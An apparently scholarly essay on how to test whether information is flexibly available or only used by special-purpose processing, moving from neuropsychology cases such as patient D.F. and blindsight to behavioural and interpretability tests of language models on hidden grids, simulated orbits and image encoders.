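David Milner, Melvyn Goodale and their colleagues showed her an upright disc with a large slot, which they set at various angles. Milner (2017), in *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?*, recalls that her descriptions of the slot's angle had little or no relation to the real angle. She also failed when they asked her only to hold a card at the matching angle, without moving her arm towards the slot. But when they asked her to post the card through the slot, she did so without difficulty, and she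 began turning her hand the right way as soon as she started to reach.

The matching test rules out the simplest explanations. D.F. didn't need words for it, and she used the same hand and card as for posting. She also couldn't give a cautious "no", because any angle at which she held the card was an answer. She showed the same pattern with blocks of different widths. As she reached for a block, the gap between her finger and thumb grew with the block's width, but when she tried to show the width with her fingers, the gap had essentially no relation to it.

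Milner and Goodale explained this with two pathways from the early visual areas. A lower, ventral stream supports recognition and report, and an upper, dorsal stream guides movements. D.F.'s injury destroyed a region of the ventral stream that processes shape. Patients with damage to the dorsal stream can show the opposite pattern. One, R.V., could easily tell irregular flat objects apart but placed her fingers so badly that the objects often slipped from her grasp.

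D.F. could use the information only in very limited ways. Her grip no longer matched a block's width if she had to wait just two seconds after it had gone, whereas healthy people can still match it after thirty. When she tried to post a T-shaped object through a T-shaped hole, she succeeded on about half the trials and was nearly always about 90 degrees out on the rest. Milner infers that she could use the orientation of one edge but couldn't combine two edges into a shape. Her skill with the card is thus a good example of special-purpose processing, which a few small changes to the task were enough to reveal.

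But when Himmelbach and colleagues later compared D.F.'s earlier results with those of 20 new control participants, they found that she was slightly but reliably worse at posting the card. Scans have also shown damage in her dorsal stream that has grown over the years. Whitwell and colleagues accept both points. When they combined the studies of her grasping, they found a modest deficit there too, but the gap between her grasping and her estimates of width was still far larger than in anyone else.

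Thomas Schenk raised more fundamental objections. He used a mirror so that D.F. saw a block where there was nothing to touch, and her grip stopped matching its width. He concluded that she normally relies on touch to make up for poor vision. Whitwell and colleagues reply that reaching for a block that isn't there is a kind of pantomime, which depends on the perception of shape that she has lost. According to *Sharing the World* (2025), Schenk also found that she did well even at perceptual judgements about positions relative to her hand, such as which dot was nearer to her finger, but badly when she had to relate the dots to another object. If he is right, her abilities depend on whether the information is centred on her own hand, not on whether she is acting or reporting. She would have somewhat more access than Milner and Goodale supposed, but only to information in that form.

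### From patients to language models

D.F. provides good evidence that premise 3 can be false of a human brain. Blindsight provides some evidence too, but it is disputed. Weiskrantz notes that only a minority of patients with damage to the primary visual cortex show blindsight, and researchers seek out these patients because their performance doesn't match what they report seeing. These cases therefore don't show how often skilled performance occurs without access, even in people.

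These patients are even less of a guide to AI systems. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, list several differences between brains and language models. They expect the brain's workspace to depend on specialised neurons, while in Claude the information available for report sits in the same units as everything else. Claude does seem to handle some information in a special-purpose way, such as the number of characters in a line, but this arrangement came from training, not injury. Some of the human failures may also have no close counterpart in language models. D.F. lost information about a block's width within two seconds of its removal, whereas a transformer can use earlier parts of its text each time it produces a new token.

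## How can a behavioural test tell flexible use from special-purpose processing?

The experiments on D.F. were informative because the slot stayed the same while her task changed from posting a card to matching or describing the slot's angle. A test of an AI system can follow the same plan, with the tester keeping one piece of information fixed and varying what the system has to do with it. Suppose the input is a letter in Spanish that never mentions its own language. The tester could ask a model to use the language in at least six ways:

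| Use | Request |
| --- | --- |
| Continue | Write the next sentence of the letter. |
| Name | What language is the letter in? |
| Infer | Which key would the writer's keyboard probably have that an English one lacks? |
| Combine | Here is another letter. Are the two in the same language? |
| Plan | Ms Costa reads Portuguese and works on Mondays. Mr Ruiz reads Spanish and works on Thursdays. When should I bring the letter in? |
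| Withhold | Tell my colleague what the letter is about without giving away its language. |

A model that could only continue the letter would resemble D.F. with her card, but one that could do all six tasks would have the information available for several quite different purposes. This would be true whether the model kept the information in one place or worked it out separately for each task.

Each task also requires abilities other than recognising the language. A model might recognise Spanish and still get the working days wrong, so the tester should ask the planning question again with the language supplied ("a letter has come in Spanish"). If the model fails this version too, its first failure is no evidence about access. Lepori and colleagues used a control of this kind. Their models had to infer the layout of a grid from a sequence of words and then learn a rule that depended on the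 layout. In the control, the prompt stated the layout, which showed how well the models could learn the rule without having to infer the layout.

A model might also answer correctly without using the language, for example because the letter mentions Madrid. To rule this out, the tester can translate the letter into Portuguese, keeping all the names and places, and give credit only if the answer changes from Thursday to Monday. Guessing between the two days will get both versions right a quarter of the time.

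The wording of the request also matters. G.Y.'s forced choices were weak evidence of access because he could get most of the information he needed from the experimenter's question. "What language is the letter in?" similarly identifies language as the relevant feature, and the planning question narrows the possible languages to two. A stricter version would give the model a staff list with everyone's languages, birthdays and parking spaces, and ask only who should get the letter.

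### How much a pass is worth

Success on a test supports flexible use only to the extent that a special-purpose system would have failed. For example, if 100 of 200 models use some piece of information flexibly, and flexible models pass a test 90% of the time while special-purpose models pass 80% of the time, then 170 models pass and 90 of them are flexible. A pass therefore raises the probability that a model is flexible only from 50% to 53%. If special-purpose models pass only 10% of the time, 100 models pass and 90 of them are flexible, so a pass raises the probability to 90%.

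Flexible systems do equally well on both tests, so the results differ only in how well special-purpose systems do. A very demanding test, such as asking for a million correctly matched adjectives, can therefore be nearly useless for telling the two kinds of system apart if special-purpose systems also do well on it.

A pass multiplies the odds on flexible use by the ratio of the two pass rates, called the likelihood ratio. This is 9/8 for the weak test and 9 for the strong one. A model would have to pass 19 independent tests like the weak one to provide at least as much evidence as one pass on the strong test.

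These rates can't be looked up, but a tester can roughly estimate the second by running the test on systems built to be special-purpose, such as a table of word sequences or a small classifier trained only to sort letters by language. If these systems do well, the test needs changing. The estimate will still be a guess for large models, because their special-purpose processes may be much better than any the tester built.

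More tests add little evidence if a special-purpose system could pass them all for the same reason. If a model passed ten independent tests of the strong kind, the odds that it uses information flexibly would rise from even to about 3.5 billion to one. But suppose all ten tests ask who should get a letter, and training may have given a special-purpose system a procedure for passing letters to people who can read them. If there is a 10% chance that such a system has this procedure, there is at least a 10% chance that it passes all ten. After the first few tests, further passes mostly rule out luck, and no number of them can raise the odds above ten to one, a probability of 91%.

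Ten tests with different purposes are better evidence of flexible use, because a special-purpose system would probably need several procedures to pass them. The tests still aren't fully independent. A model that had learned to label every text with its language and to look up facts about the label it had printed might pass many of them with those two skills.

### Tasks the system has not practised

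A special-purpose system does best on the tasks its training prepared it for, so a tester can lower its pass rate mainly by choosing other tasks. New inputs alone aren't enough. For example, Lepori and colleagues placed unrelated words at random on a grid and showed the model a long walk from word to neighbouring word. Sixteen words can fill a four-by-four grid in about 21 trillion ways, so a model can't have memorised the layout. But it could still continue the walk by copying, since it has already seen which words follow which.

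The researchers therefore also gave the models examples of a rule linking each word to another, such as the word two steps below it, and asked them to apply the rule to a new word. The walk never goes straight from a word to the one two steps down, so copying a step from the walk doesn't help. If the rule were only one step, a model that picked at random from the neighbours it had seen would be right about 30% of the time on a grid.

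An unfamiliar combination of familiar parts works similarly. Suppose an office puts letters written in languages with grammatical gender in the blue tray, unless they arrive on a prime-numbered date. A model has probably practised recognising Spanish, classifying languages and spotting primes, but it is unlikely to have a procedure for combining all three. But the model can fail in more ways, so the tester needs a control for each part.

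A delay can also make a task harder for a special-purpose process, which may use information immediately without storing it, as happened when D.F. reached for blocks. The tester can put several pages about something else between the letter and the question, though the delay in the grid experiments was only a few formatting tokens. Success after a delay is weaker evidence of flexible use in a transformer than in a person, because the model can go back to the letter and identify its language when the question arrives.

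An effect that outlasts a delay is evidence of flexible use only if the system then does something different with the information. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) looks at repetition priming, in which a word becomes easier to process after it has already appeared. The paper follows psychology in treating automatic processing as fast and resistant to interference, and controlled processing as slower and easily disrupted. Some models showed priming whatever text came in between, and the paper counts this as a sign of automatic processing. A delay test counts surviving the delay in favour of flexible use, but priming doesn't qualify, because the system does not use the first appearance of the word for a new purpose when the word appears again.

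Contamination is the presence of a test's questions, or close copies of them, in the training text. It often happens because published tests spread across the internet and later models train on them. A tester can write new questions and keep them private, or change the names and numbers in a published test and see whether the score falls. Anyone with access to the training text can also search it, although a search for exact wording will miss translations and paraphrases. These checks address only memorised answers, and a model may still answer a new question using a procedure for that type of question, learned from thousands of similar ones.

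### Inclusion and exclusion

In most tests, special-purpose processing and flexible use favour the same answer. In 1991, the psychologist Larry Jacoby devised a procedure that makes them favour different answers by asking people to withhold an answer. Debner and Jacoby (1994), in *Unconscious Perception*, applied it to words that people barely had time to see. They flashed a word such as "elastic", showed its first letters, "ela", and asked people to complete them.

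Under the inclusion instruction, people should complete the letters with the flashed word. Under the exclusion instruction, they should use a different word. Under both, people who didn't see the flashed word should give the first word that comes to mind. A person who saw "elastic" can follow either instruction. If the word affected a person who didn't see it, "elastic" may be the first word that comes to mind, and they will then give it under either instruction.

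Let *R* be the probability of controlled use, meaning that the person can do with the word what the instruction requires. Let *A* be the probability that the automatic influence of the word is enough to produce it. Under inclusion, people give the word if they have control of it, or if they lack control and the automatic influence produces it:

*I* = *R* + *A*(1 − *R*)

Under exclusion, they give the word only by mistake, when control fails and the automatic influence takes over:

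*E* = *A*(1 − *R*)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *R* = *I* − *E*, and so *A* = *E*/(1 − *R*). Suppose people give the flashed word on 80% of inclusion trials and 30% of exclusion trials. Then *R* is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50, and *A* is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60. They had control of the word half the time, and when they didn't, they still gave it on 60% of trials. The 80% inclusion score alone would have greatly overstated their access to the word.

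Some of those slips would have happened anyway, because "elastic" is a natural way to complete "ela". Debner and Jacoby assume that the influence of the flashed word adds to this baseline rate. If people who had seen no word wrote "elastic" 20% of the time, the flash would account for 0.40 of the 0.60.

The equations work only if *R* and *A* are independent, meaning the automatic influence is equally likely to produce the word whether or not the person has control of it. This is a strong assumption. Hirshman (1998) notes in *On the logic of testing the independence assumption in the process-dissociation procedure* that many things, such as how common a word is, could make it both easier to use deliberately and more likely to come to mind automatically.

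Suppose half the words are vivid, with *R* = 0.8 and *A* = 0.9, and the rest are faint, with *R* = 0.2 and *A* = 0.3. The true averages are 0.50 and 0.60, as before, but people will now give the word on 71% of inclusion trials and 21% of exclusion trials. The formulas still give *R* = 0.50, but they put *A* at 0.42. They underestimate the automatic influence because it is strongest for the words people are best able to hold back.

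Curran and Hintzman (1995), in *Violations of the Independence Assumption in Process Dissociation*, reported signs of this in word-completion experiments. When they showed the words for longer, the estimate of *R* rose but the estimate of *A* fell, though there is no obvious reason why a longer look should weaken the automatic influence. They also found correlations between the two estimates. Jacoby, Begg and Toth (1997), in *In defense of functional independence*, replied that even very high correlations across words probably have trivial effects, and that the odd results came from using the procedure under unsuitable conditions.

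Both sides could be right about different sets of words, because the error depends on how much the words vary as well as on how closely *R* and *A* are correlated. If the vivid words had *R* = 0.6 and *A* = 0.7, and the faint ones 0.4 and 0.5, *R* and *A* would still be perfectly correlated, but the estimate of *A* would be 0.58, close to the true average of 0.6. Hirshman adds that finding the same *A* in different conditions doesn't establish independence, since other assumptions predict the same result. He recommends comparing how well models with and without the independence assumption fit the data. Two scores aren't enough for this, because a model without independence has three unknowns.

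Even without the formulas, we can conclude that if people give the forbidden word more often than they would have without seeing it, the word influenced them in a way they didn't control. Persaud and Cowey (2008), in *Blindsight is unlike normal conscious vision*, used this reasoning with G.Y. They showed him a pattern of stripes in the upper or lower part of his visual field and asked him to name the opposite position. He could do this on his good side. On his blind side he tended to name the real position, and he made more of these errors as the contrast of the stripes increased.

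Caution about reporting doesn't easily explain this, because nobody asked G.Y. whether he saw anything. If he had no information, he would have been wrong about half the time. Stronger contrast should have helped him if he had poor information that he could use freely. He did worse with stronger contrast, which suggests that the position of the stripes affected his answer but wasn't available for him to reverse. This is better evidence of special-purpose processing than a high score in forced choice, though it comes from a single patient.

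A failure to exclude can have other causes. *Exclusion Failure Does Not Demonstrate Unconscious Perception* describes experiments on masked words, which are hard to see because another image follows them so quickly. In the first experiment, people made more errors with masked words, as usual. But unlike in an earlier study, they didn't make fewer errors when the words stayed visible for longer. People who fail to leave out a word they had time to read may be losing track of the instruction. This is less likely for G.Y., because he succeeded on his good side.

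The test is easy to adapt for language models. According to Dehaene and Naccache, researchers at Anthropic wrote a passage that mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and asked Claude to name either the country it implied or a different one. Removing an early internal representation of the country made Claude much worse at avoiding it but hardly affected naming. A tester could compute *R* and *A* from a set of such passages, but their independence is doubtful, since each extra hint about Paris probably makes France both easier to identify and harder to suppress. A special-purpose system could also pass by always printing the second most likely country. A task such as telling a colleague about a letter without revealing its language is harder to fake, because there is no single word to skip.

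### Two tests from neuroscience

Dehaene and Naccache propose two further tests for AI systems, both of which researchers already use on people. In both, the answer depends on something that came before the latest input. Dehaene and Naccache regard success as a sign of conscious access, in a functional sense close to Block's.

Bekinschtein, Dehaene and colleagues introduced the local-global test in *Neural signature of the conscious processing of auditory regularities* (2009). A listener hears groups of five sounds. The first four are identical, and the fifth either matches them (AAAAA) or differs (AAAAB). In some blocks AAAAB is the usual group, so the listener comes to expect the odd sound at the end. A rare AAAAA then fits the local pattern, in which A follows A, but breaks the global one. Perez, Valente and colleagues explain in *Auditory Event-Related “Global Effect” Predicts Recovery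 of Overt Consciousness* (2021) that breaking the local pattern causes an early response in the auditory cortex even when people aren't paying attention, while breaking the global pattern causes a later and more widespread response. Among people given no instructions, this later response occurred only in those who could report that the global pattern had been broken.

In delay conditioning, the standard procedure, a tone begins just before a puff of air to the eye and the two end together. People learn to blink at the tone. In trace conditioning, the puff comes half a second to a second after the tone ends. Clark and Squire (1998), in *Classical Conditioning and Brain Systems*, found that amnesic patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, learned normally without the gap but couldn't learn with it. Healthy volunteers learned with the gap only if they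 became aware that the puff followed the tone, but awareness made no difference when there was no gap.

Later work makes this contrast less certain. *Awareness is necessary for differential trace and delay eyeblink conditioning in humans* (2011) used the same procedure and found learning only in people aware of the connection, with or without the gap. *Fishnition* cites evidence of trace conditioning with masked stimuli and in patients in a vegetative state, and notes that honeybees and fruit flies can learn this way. If that evidence holds, special-purpose learning may be enough to pass the test.

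A more basic problem is that the gap doesn't make the task hard for a transformer in the way it does for a brain. A brain has to retain the tone after it ends, but a transformer still has the whole earlier text, and as Dehaene and Naccache themselves say, its attention mechanism can reach distant tokens as easily as recent ones. Special-purpose processing could also pass the local-global test. In a text made of AAAAB groups, an A follows an A three times out of four, so a system that looked only at the previous letter would expect another A at the end of a group. But a table that listed what usually follows four A's would correctly predict B. A correct prediction is therefore weak evidence of flexible use, like a pass on the test that 80% of special-purpose systems pass.

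Jack Lindsey of Anthropic suggested a version of trace conditioning that examines the model's internal states as well as its answers. The model reads word sequences in which the first word determines the last, so that "river" always comes last when "violin" comes first, with a varying number of unrelated words in between. Researchers then disable the J-space, a set of internal states linked to words the model is disposed to say, and check which predictions get worse. In preliminary results, these were the predictions across longer gaps. The test relies on disabling the J-space because the model could predict the last word correctly with or without a shared store.

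### What a failure shows

Passing a test can be strong evidence of flexible use even when failing it is only weak evidence against it. Suppose flexible systems pass a hard test 30% of the time and special-purpose systems pass it 3% of the time. Starting from even odds, a pass raises the probability of flexible use to 91%, but a failure lowers it only to 42%, because most flexible systems fail too.

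The local-global test has this property in hospitals. Perez and colleagues recorded the brain responses of patients with disorders of consciousness and checked on them six months later. Of the 143 survivors whose outcome they knew, 92 had become conscious, which the researchers defined as clearly able to communicate. The late response to a broken global pattern had appeared in 32 of these 92 patients and in 8 of the other 51. A patient with the response therefore had an 80% chance of a good outcome, compared with 64% for the survivors as a whole. A patient without it still had a 58% chance. (When the researchers left out patients who had already regained consciousness by the time of the recording, the response no longer predicted recovery.)

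Language models can fail for many reasons unrelated to access. The request may be ambiguous, or the model may have learned to decline it. For instance, a model trained not to guess where people come from might refuse to say anything about the writer of the letter, although it could use the same information to choose a translator. The required form of the answer can also cause failure. A model that reads text as tokens may have trouble spelling "Spanish" backwards, and a model limited to one word can't write a plan.

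The usual remedy is to ask in several ways, but a system that guesses on a yes-or-no question has a 97% chance of being right at least once in five attempts. The tester should therefore choose the best wording with one set of letters and score the model on another. Adding solved examples to the prompt, or training the model briefly on the task, can also reveal what it can do. But the more help the model gets, the more likely it is to have learned a procedure for this one task from that help, in which case the tester has created the access that the test was supposed to detect.

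A failure is stronger evidence when the model passes the controls. Suppose a model can answer the planning question when it is told the letter's language, and can answer similar questions about the letter's date. If it still fails, across several wordings, when it has to use the language without being told it, then the language probably isn't available to it for planning. This conclusion covers only planning under the conditions of the test.

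### Which system is under test

The same model may fail to work out the right day for the letter in a single forward pass but succeed if it can write down the steps before answering. Dehaene and Naccache similarly distinguish a single pass, which lacks the loops that sustain activity in the brain, from a model that keeps producing text, which forms a kind of loop.

Suppose a model chooses the right day 55% of the time without written reasoning and 95% of the time with it. Someone who wants to use it in an office can reasonably say that it has access to the language of a letter. Someone studying what its layers make available to one another should say that there is little sign of access for choosing the day within a single pass. These statements are compatible because the first is about the model with its written reasoning and the second is about a single pass. A tester who reports only that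 "the model" succeeded leaves it unclear which they mean.

Written reasoning also changes what several of the tests measure. In the violin test, a model can write "the first word was violin" just before it predicts the last word, which removes the gap the tester put there. In an exclusion test, it may name France in its reasoning and then avoid it in the answer, so the tester has to decide beforehand whether that counts as withholding. The six tasks about the letter become less independent if the model begins each one by writing that the letter is in Spanish. Success then shows that the model can name the language and use a sentence it has just written, but not that the information was available for the other purposes before the model wrote it down.

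A test of a single pass should count only the first token of the answer. Even a short answer may contain several tokens, and each one after the first comes from a new pass that can read the earlier ones. Some commercial models also write reasoning that the user doesn't see, so the tester has to find out whether it can be switched off.

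## Do language models reuse what an input has taught them when the task changes?

Language models often fail to reuse what an input has taught them when the task changes, although the newest models fail less often and writing out their reasoning can help. Researchers test this by teaching a model something, through its prompt or its training, and then changing the task. A model that fails the new task may never have encoded the information, may have encoded it without using it, or may not have learned what the new task was.

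### Words on a hidden grid

Lepori and colleagues designed their grid experiments to separate these explanations. The model reads a sequence of words generated by a random walk between neighbours on a hidden square grid of 16 or 25 words. In another version, the words lie on a line, and the model reads randomly chosen pairs of neighbours. They tested four models with publicly available weights: Google's Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion.

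As the sequence gets longer, the models' vectors for the words generally come to mirror the layout. To measure this, the researchers averaged each word's vectors over a window of 50 tokens and computed two quantities. Dirichlet energy is low when neighbouring words have similar vectors. If *h*ᵢ is the average vector for word *i*, it is

*E* = (sum of ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖² over neighbouring words) / (sum of ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖² over all pairs of words)

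Suppose the words A, B and C lie on a line in that order, and their vectors are the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The squared distances between neighbours add up to 1 + 1 = 2, and those between all three pairs add up to 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, so the energy is 2/6, or 0.33. If B and C swapped vectors, the sum for neighbours would be 4 + 1 = 5 and the energy would be 5/6, or 0.83.

Distance correlation also takes account of words that are far apart. It is the correlation between how far apart two words' vectors are and how many steps apart the words are on the grid. In the example, it is 1 before the swap and −0.5 after it.

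The researchers then asked the models for the next word of the walk and counted any neighbour of the last word as correct. In the immediate condition, the walk formed the start of the model's own reply, so the model only had to continue it. In the delayed condition, the walk was in the user's message, separated from the reply by a few formatting tokens. Across a thousand random placements of the words, the models reliably gave a valid word in the immediate condition but struggled in the delayed one.

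Poor encoding doesn't explain the difference, since both measures were about the same in the two conditions and, if anything, slightly better in the delayed one. Walks of 1,500 words didn't help. The models seem to have encoded the layout but failed to use it, though some failures may have come from the instruction about how to reply, which they had to follow only in the delayed condition.

Success in the immediate condition isn't clear evidence that the model uses what the input taught it either, because copying could explain it. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Belief or Circuitry?* using walks that mixed two layouts. The model encoded both layouts at once, and changing its internal signal for the layout shifted its predictions in the matching direction. They conclude that copying and inference about the layout probably operate in parallel.

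Copying helps less when the task is to apply a rule. The rules were one step down, two steps down and, on the larger grid, two steps down and one across. The models usually saw ten examples of a rule before getting a new word to apply it to. They did badly on nearly all the rules. The best results were about 40%, for the one-step and two-step rules on the four-by-four grid.

Even 40% is not much better than guessing. For the one-step rule, naming a random neighbour would be right 33% of the time on the small grid, and about 53% of the time on a line, where most words have only two neighbours. Naming a neighbour doesn't work for the two-step rule, but a model could guess by elimination. Only eight words on the small grid have a word two steps below them, so the prompt contained six examples. Those examples and the new word use up 13 of the 16 words, because the inputs all come from the top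 two rows and the outputs from the bottom two, so no word can appear twice. The answer must be one of the three remaining words, and picking one at random would be right a third of the time.

When the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, accuracy rose a good deal, and some models scored above 75% on the small grid. Those models could learn the rule, so their main difficulty was with the layout. Other models did less well even with the coordinates, probably in part because of the rule. A word's vectors also reflected the layout less accurately in the examples than in the walk, so much of the layout information the models had formed while reading the walk was missing where they needed it to learn the rule.

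The models may not have recognised that the examples had anything to do with the walk. Lepori and colleagues put three completed versions of the task first, all with the same words in the same places, and the models still did poorly. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) used demonstrations that each put the words in different places. These improved the results of nine models from seven families, even when the demonstrations used a different shape of grid.

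In the three Qwen3 models that Matsutani and colleagues studied most closely, an observer could decode the layout about equally well with 0 or 32 demonstrations, so the demonstrations didn't improve the encoding. But they moved the information to different directions in the vectors, and removing it then harmed the predictions more than it had without demonstrations, relative to removing random directions. This is good evidence that the models originally failed largely because they didn't use the information they had encoded. However, the demonstrations may also have taught the models a new procedure for grids.

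### When the model can write first

Lepori and colleagues gave the rule task to four models that write out their reasoning: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5. Some did fairly well on the one-step and two-step rules when the words were on a line, but accuracy collapsed on grids. Most of the models were still good at naming a valid next word on the same grids, so success at continuing the walk was a poor guide to whether a model could do anything else with the layout.

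The two Gemini models applied the rule almost perfectly when the prompt stated the layout, so they had no trouble learning the rule. They were less reliable at describing the layout from the walk alone. They sometimes failed even though the researchers accepted any description that mentioned a grid of the right size, including one that put every word in the wrong place. Their main difficulty was therefore getting from the walk to a usable layout. Without access to the models' internal vectors, it is impossible to know whether they encoded the layout but couldn't retrieve it.

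Turning off written reasoning sometimes raised Gemini Flash's scores considerably, while limiting Gemini Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning generally lowered its scores. Lepori and colleagues speculate that Flash may do better when it has to rely on its internal representations instead of a faulty written account.

*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) shows more directly how writing can help, using puzzles in which a model has to rearrange blocks by actions such as "pick up" and "put down". The prompt for the disguised version gives the same rules but replaces the names with unrelated words, so "pick up" might become "attack". QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles and 35% of the disguised ones. GPT-4.1 fell from 92% to 18%, and the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-32B from 38% to zero.

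As QwQ reasoned, often for more than 15,000 tokens, its vectors for "attack" became more like its vectors for the same action under other false names. Inserting these later vectors near the start of its reasoning raised its accuracy on disguised puzzles from 33% to as much as 43%, so the new encoding was useful. When the researchers gave QwQ's reasoning to the base model from which QwQ was made, that model's vectors changed in much the same way, so the ability to form the encoding wasn't special to QwQ. Reasoning training may help here mainly because it leads the model to produce a text long enough for its vectors to adapt.

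The old meanings of the words still interfered. QwQ's accuracy ranged from 5% to 47% depending on the false names, and was lowest when the names made sense together in some other way, such as "plant" and "harvest". A model that used only the stated rules would do equally well with any set of names.

All these models were old by late 2026, and newer ones can do much more without written reasoning. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the model has to infer a new rule from a few examples and apply it. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 55% of these correctly without written reasoning, compared with 1% for GPT-5.5. The model can see the grids in these puzzles, so this result doesn't prove that Astra could work out a hidden one. But after such a large improvement, it is risky to assume that the best current models still fail on word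 grids.

### Orbits without gravity

A model can also fail to reuse what it learned in training. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. The model learned to predict the planets' next positions from their coordinates at regular intervals. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position for solar systems that were not in its training data.

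The astronomer Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, from the fact that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton's laws explained the ellipses and applied to many other problems. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether their model had learned something like Newton's laws or only something like Kepler's ellipses. In Newtonian mechanics, the state of a system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies, which determine what happens next.

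Their method, the inductive-bias probe, examines how a model generalises from a few examples. Any small set of examples fits many different rules, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some of these rules instead of others. The probe has three steps:

1. Invent many small tasks in which the right answer depends only on the state.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each task, which means training it a little further on examples of that task.
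3. Compare the copies' predictions for new inputs.

If the model organises orbits by their state, each copy should give similar answers for two orbits in nearly the same state, and often different answers for orbits in very different states. No single extrapolation is correct, so the researchers compared the model with an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state, on 100 tasks with 100 examples each. The orbit model did poorly, often giving similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

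They also fine-tuned the model to predict the force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses, *r* is the distance between the bodies and *G* is a constant. After training on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest badly. The researchers then trained it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems and had a program search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The program found Newton's law every time from the predictions of even a method that was given the true state and averaged the two most similar examples.

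A planet much lighter than its sun follows nearly the same orbit whatever its mass, so the coordinates don't reveal the mass to the model. The experiments largely allow for this. For our own solar system, the researchers scaled the forces on each planet so that the largest was 1, which removes the effect of mass. For the simulated systems, they included two force values from each test system in the training data, so that the model only had to work out the effect of distance. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably, and that model did no better.

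The probe never examines the model's internal vectors, so it can't show whether the model failed to represent the state or represented it in a form that fine-tuning didn't pick up. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up that looks for the cause, says that gravitational forces fail to emerge in the model's internal representations, but the probe alone doesn't establish that.

The researchers' results with the board game Othello give a better idea of what a model learns instead. The model reads only a list of moves, which determines the position of every piece. After training on 20 million games, a transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. For the probe, the researchers gave each board position a random label of 0 or 1 and fine-tuned the model on 100 examples. They scored how consistently it gave the same label to different lists of moves that led to the same board,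 and how well it distinguished different boards. On both scores, 0 means no better than an uninformative model and 1 means perfect.

The transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no previous training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves did not help on this test. The trained model had particular trouble telling apart boards with the same legal next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to reproduce the whole board, it often misplaced pieces in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. It seems to have learned mainly what it needed to predict moves, much as D.F. could use a slot's angle to post a card but could not describe the angle.

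But the trained transformer could use some of what it had learned about the board for a purpose other than predicting moves. When the new task was to say which player had more pieces, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the untrained one. Across the five types of model in the study, those with better scores on the probe also tended to do better on new tasks of this kind.

Large language models know Newton's law from their training text, so they needed a different test. Vafa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of those times, labelled only as "outcomes". Asked to fill in the other 440 outcomes, the models mostly did badly, although they could reason at length first. The pattern was fairly easy to find. In the researchers' example, multiplying each of the first two outcomes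 by the square of the planet's distance from the sun gives the same number to within 0.1%.

Any of these models could have stated the law of gravity if asked, so the failure was in recognising that it applied. This resembles the forced-choice problem in blindsight, because a prompt that mentioned forces would have supplied the idea that the models had to produce unaided. But the test covered only five solar systems and used models from 2025, so it is weak evidence about models from late 2026.

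### Images that the language model doesn't use

Encoding is easier to separate from use in models that answer questions about images, because these models usually have distinct parts. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, a small network called a projector converts these into a form the language model can process, and the language model writes the answer. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of such models with the information that can be read directly from the encoder.

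They chose six tasks that require looking at the picture but little background knowledge. For matching tasks, they compared the encoder's vector at a marked point with its vectors at four candidate points and chose the most similar. Only judging depth required them to train an extra component. They also gave the full model a blank image, to see how well it could do from the question alone. These are the results with the encoder DINOv2:

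| Task | Encoder alone | Full model | Full model, blank image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match a part of an object to the same part of a similar object | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Match a point in two photographs of the same scene | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Say which of two objects is closer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Match parts of objects that have the same function | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
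| Say which of two pictures shares the style of a third | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Find the image that shows a different object | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

On several tasks, the full model did no better with the picture than without it. The three other encoders gave similar results, as did three more widely used models (InternVL, Phi-3-V and Qwen-VL), whose developers had trained the encoder to work with the rest of the model.

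The information reached the language model, where Fu and colleagues could read it from the vectors in most layers, though for some tasks the amount they could read fell sharply in the last layer. Adjusting the prompt automatically on a thousand examples brought only small gains, so the main problem wasn't that the model misunderstood the question. They then fine-tuned the encoder, the projector and the language model separately on 5,000 examples of each task, changing the same number of parameters each time. On most tasks, changing the language model helped most, which suggests that the main failure was in how it used the information.

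But the comparison is somewhat unfair to the full model. Fu and colleagues knew what each task required and picked a calculation to suit it, such as comparing the vectors at two points. The language model would have had to find a suitable calculation itself, and its training may never have required one. It may therefore have failed partly because it hadn't learned the task. That would explain why the model doesn't use the information, but the information is still decodable, and the model still answers as though it were absent.

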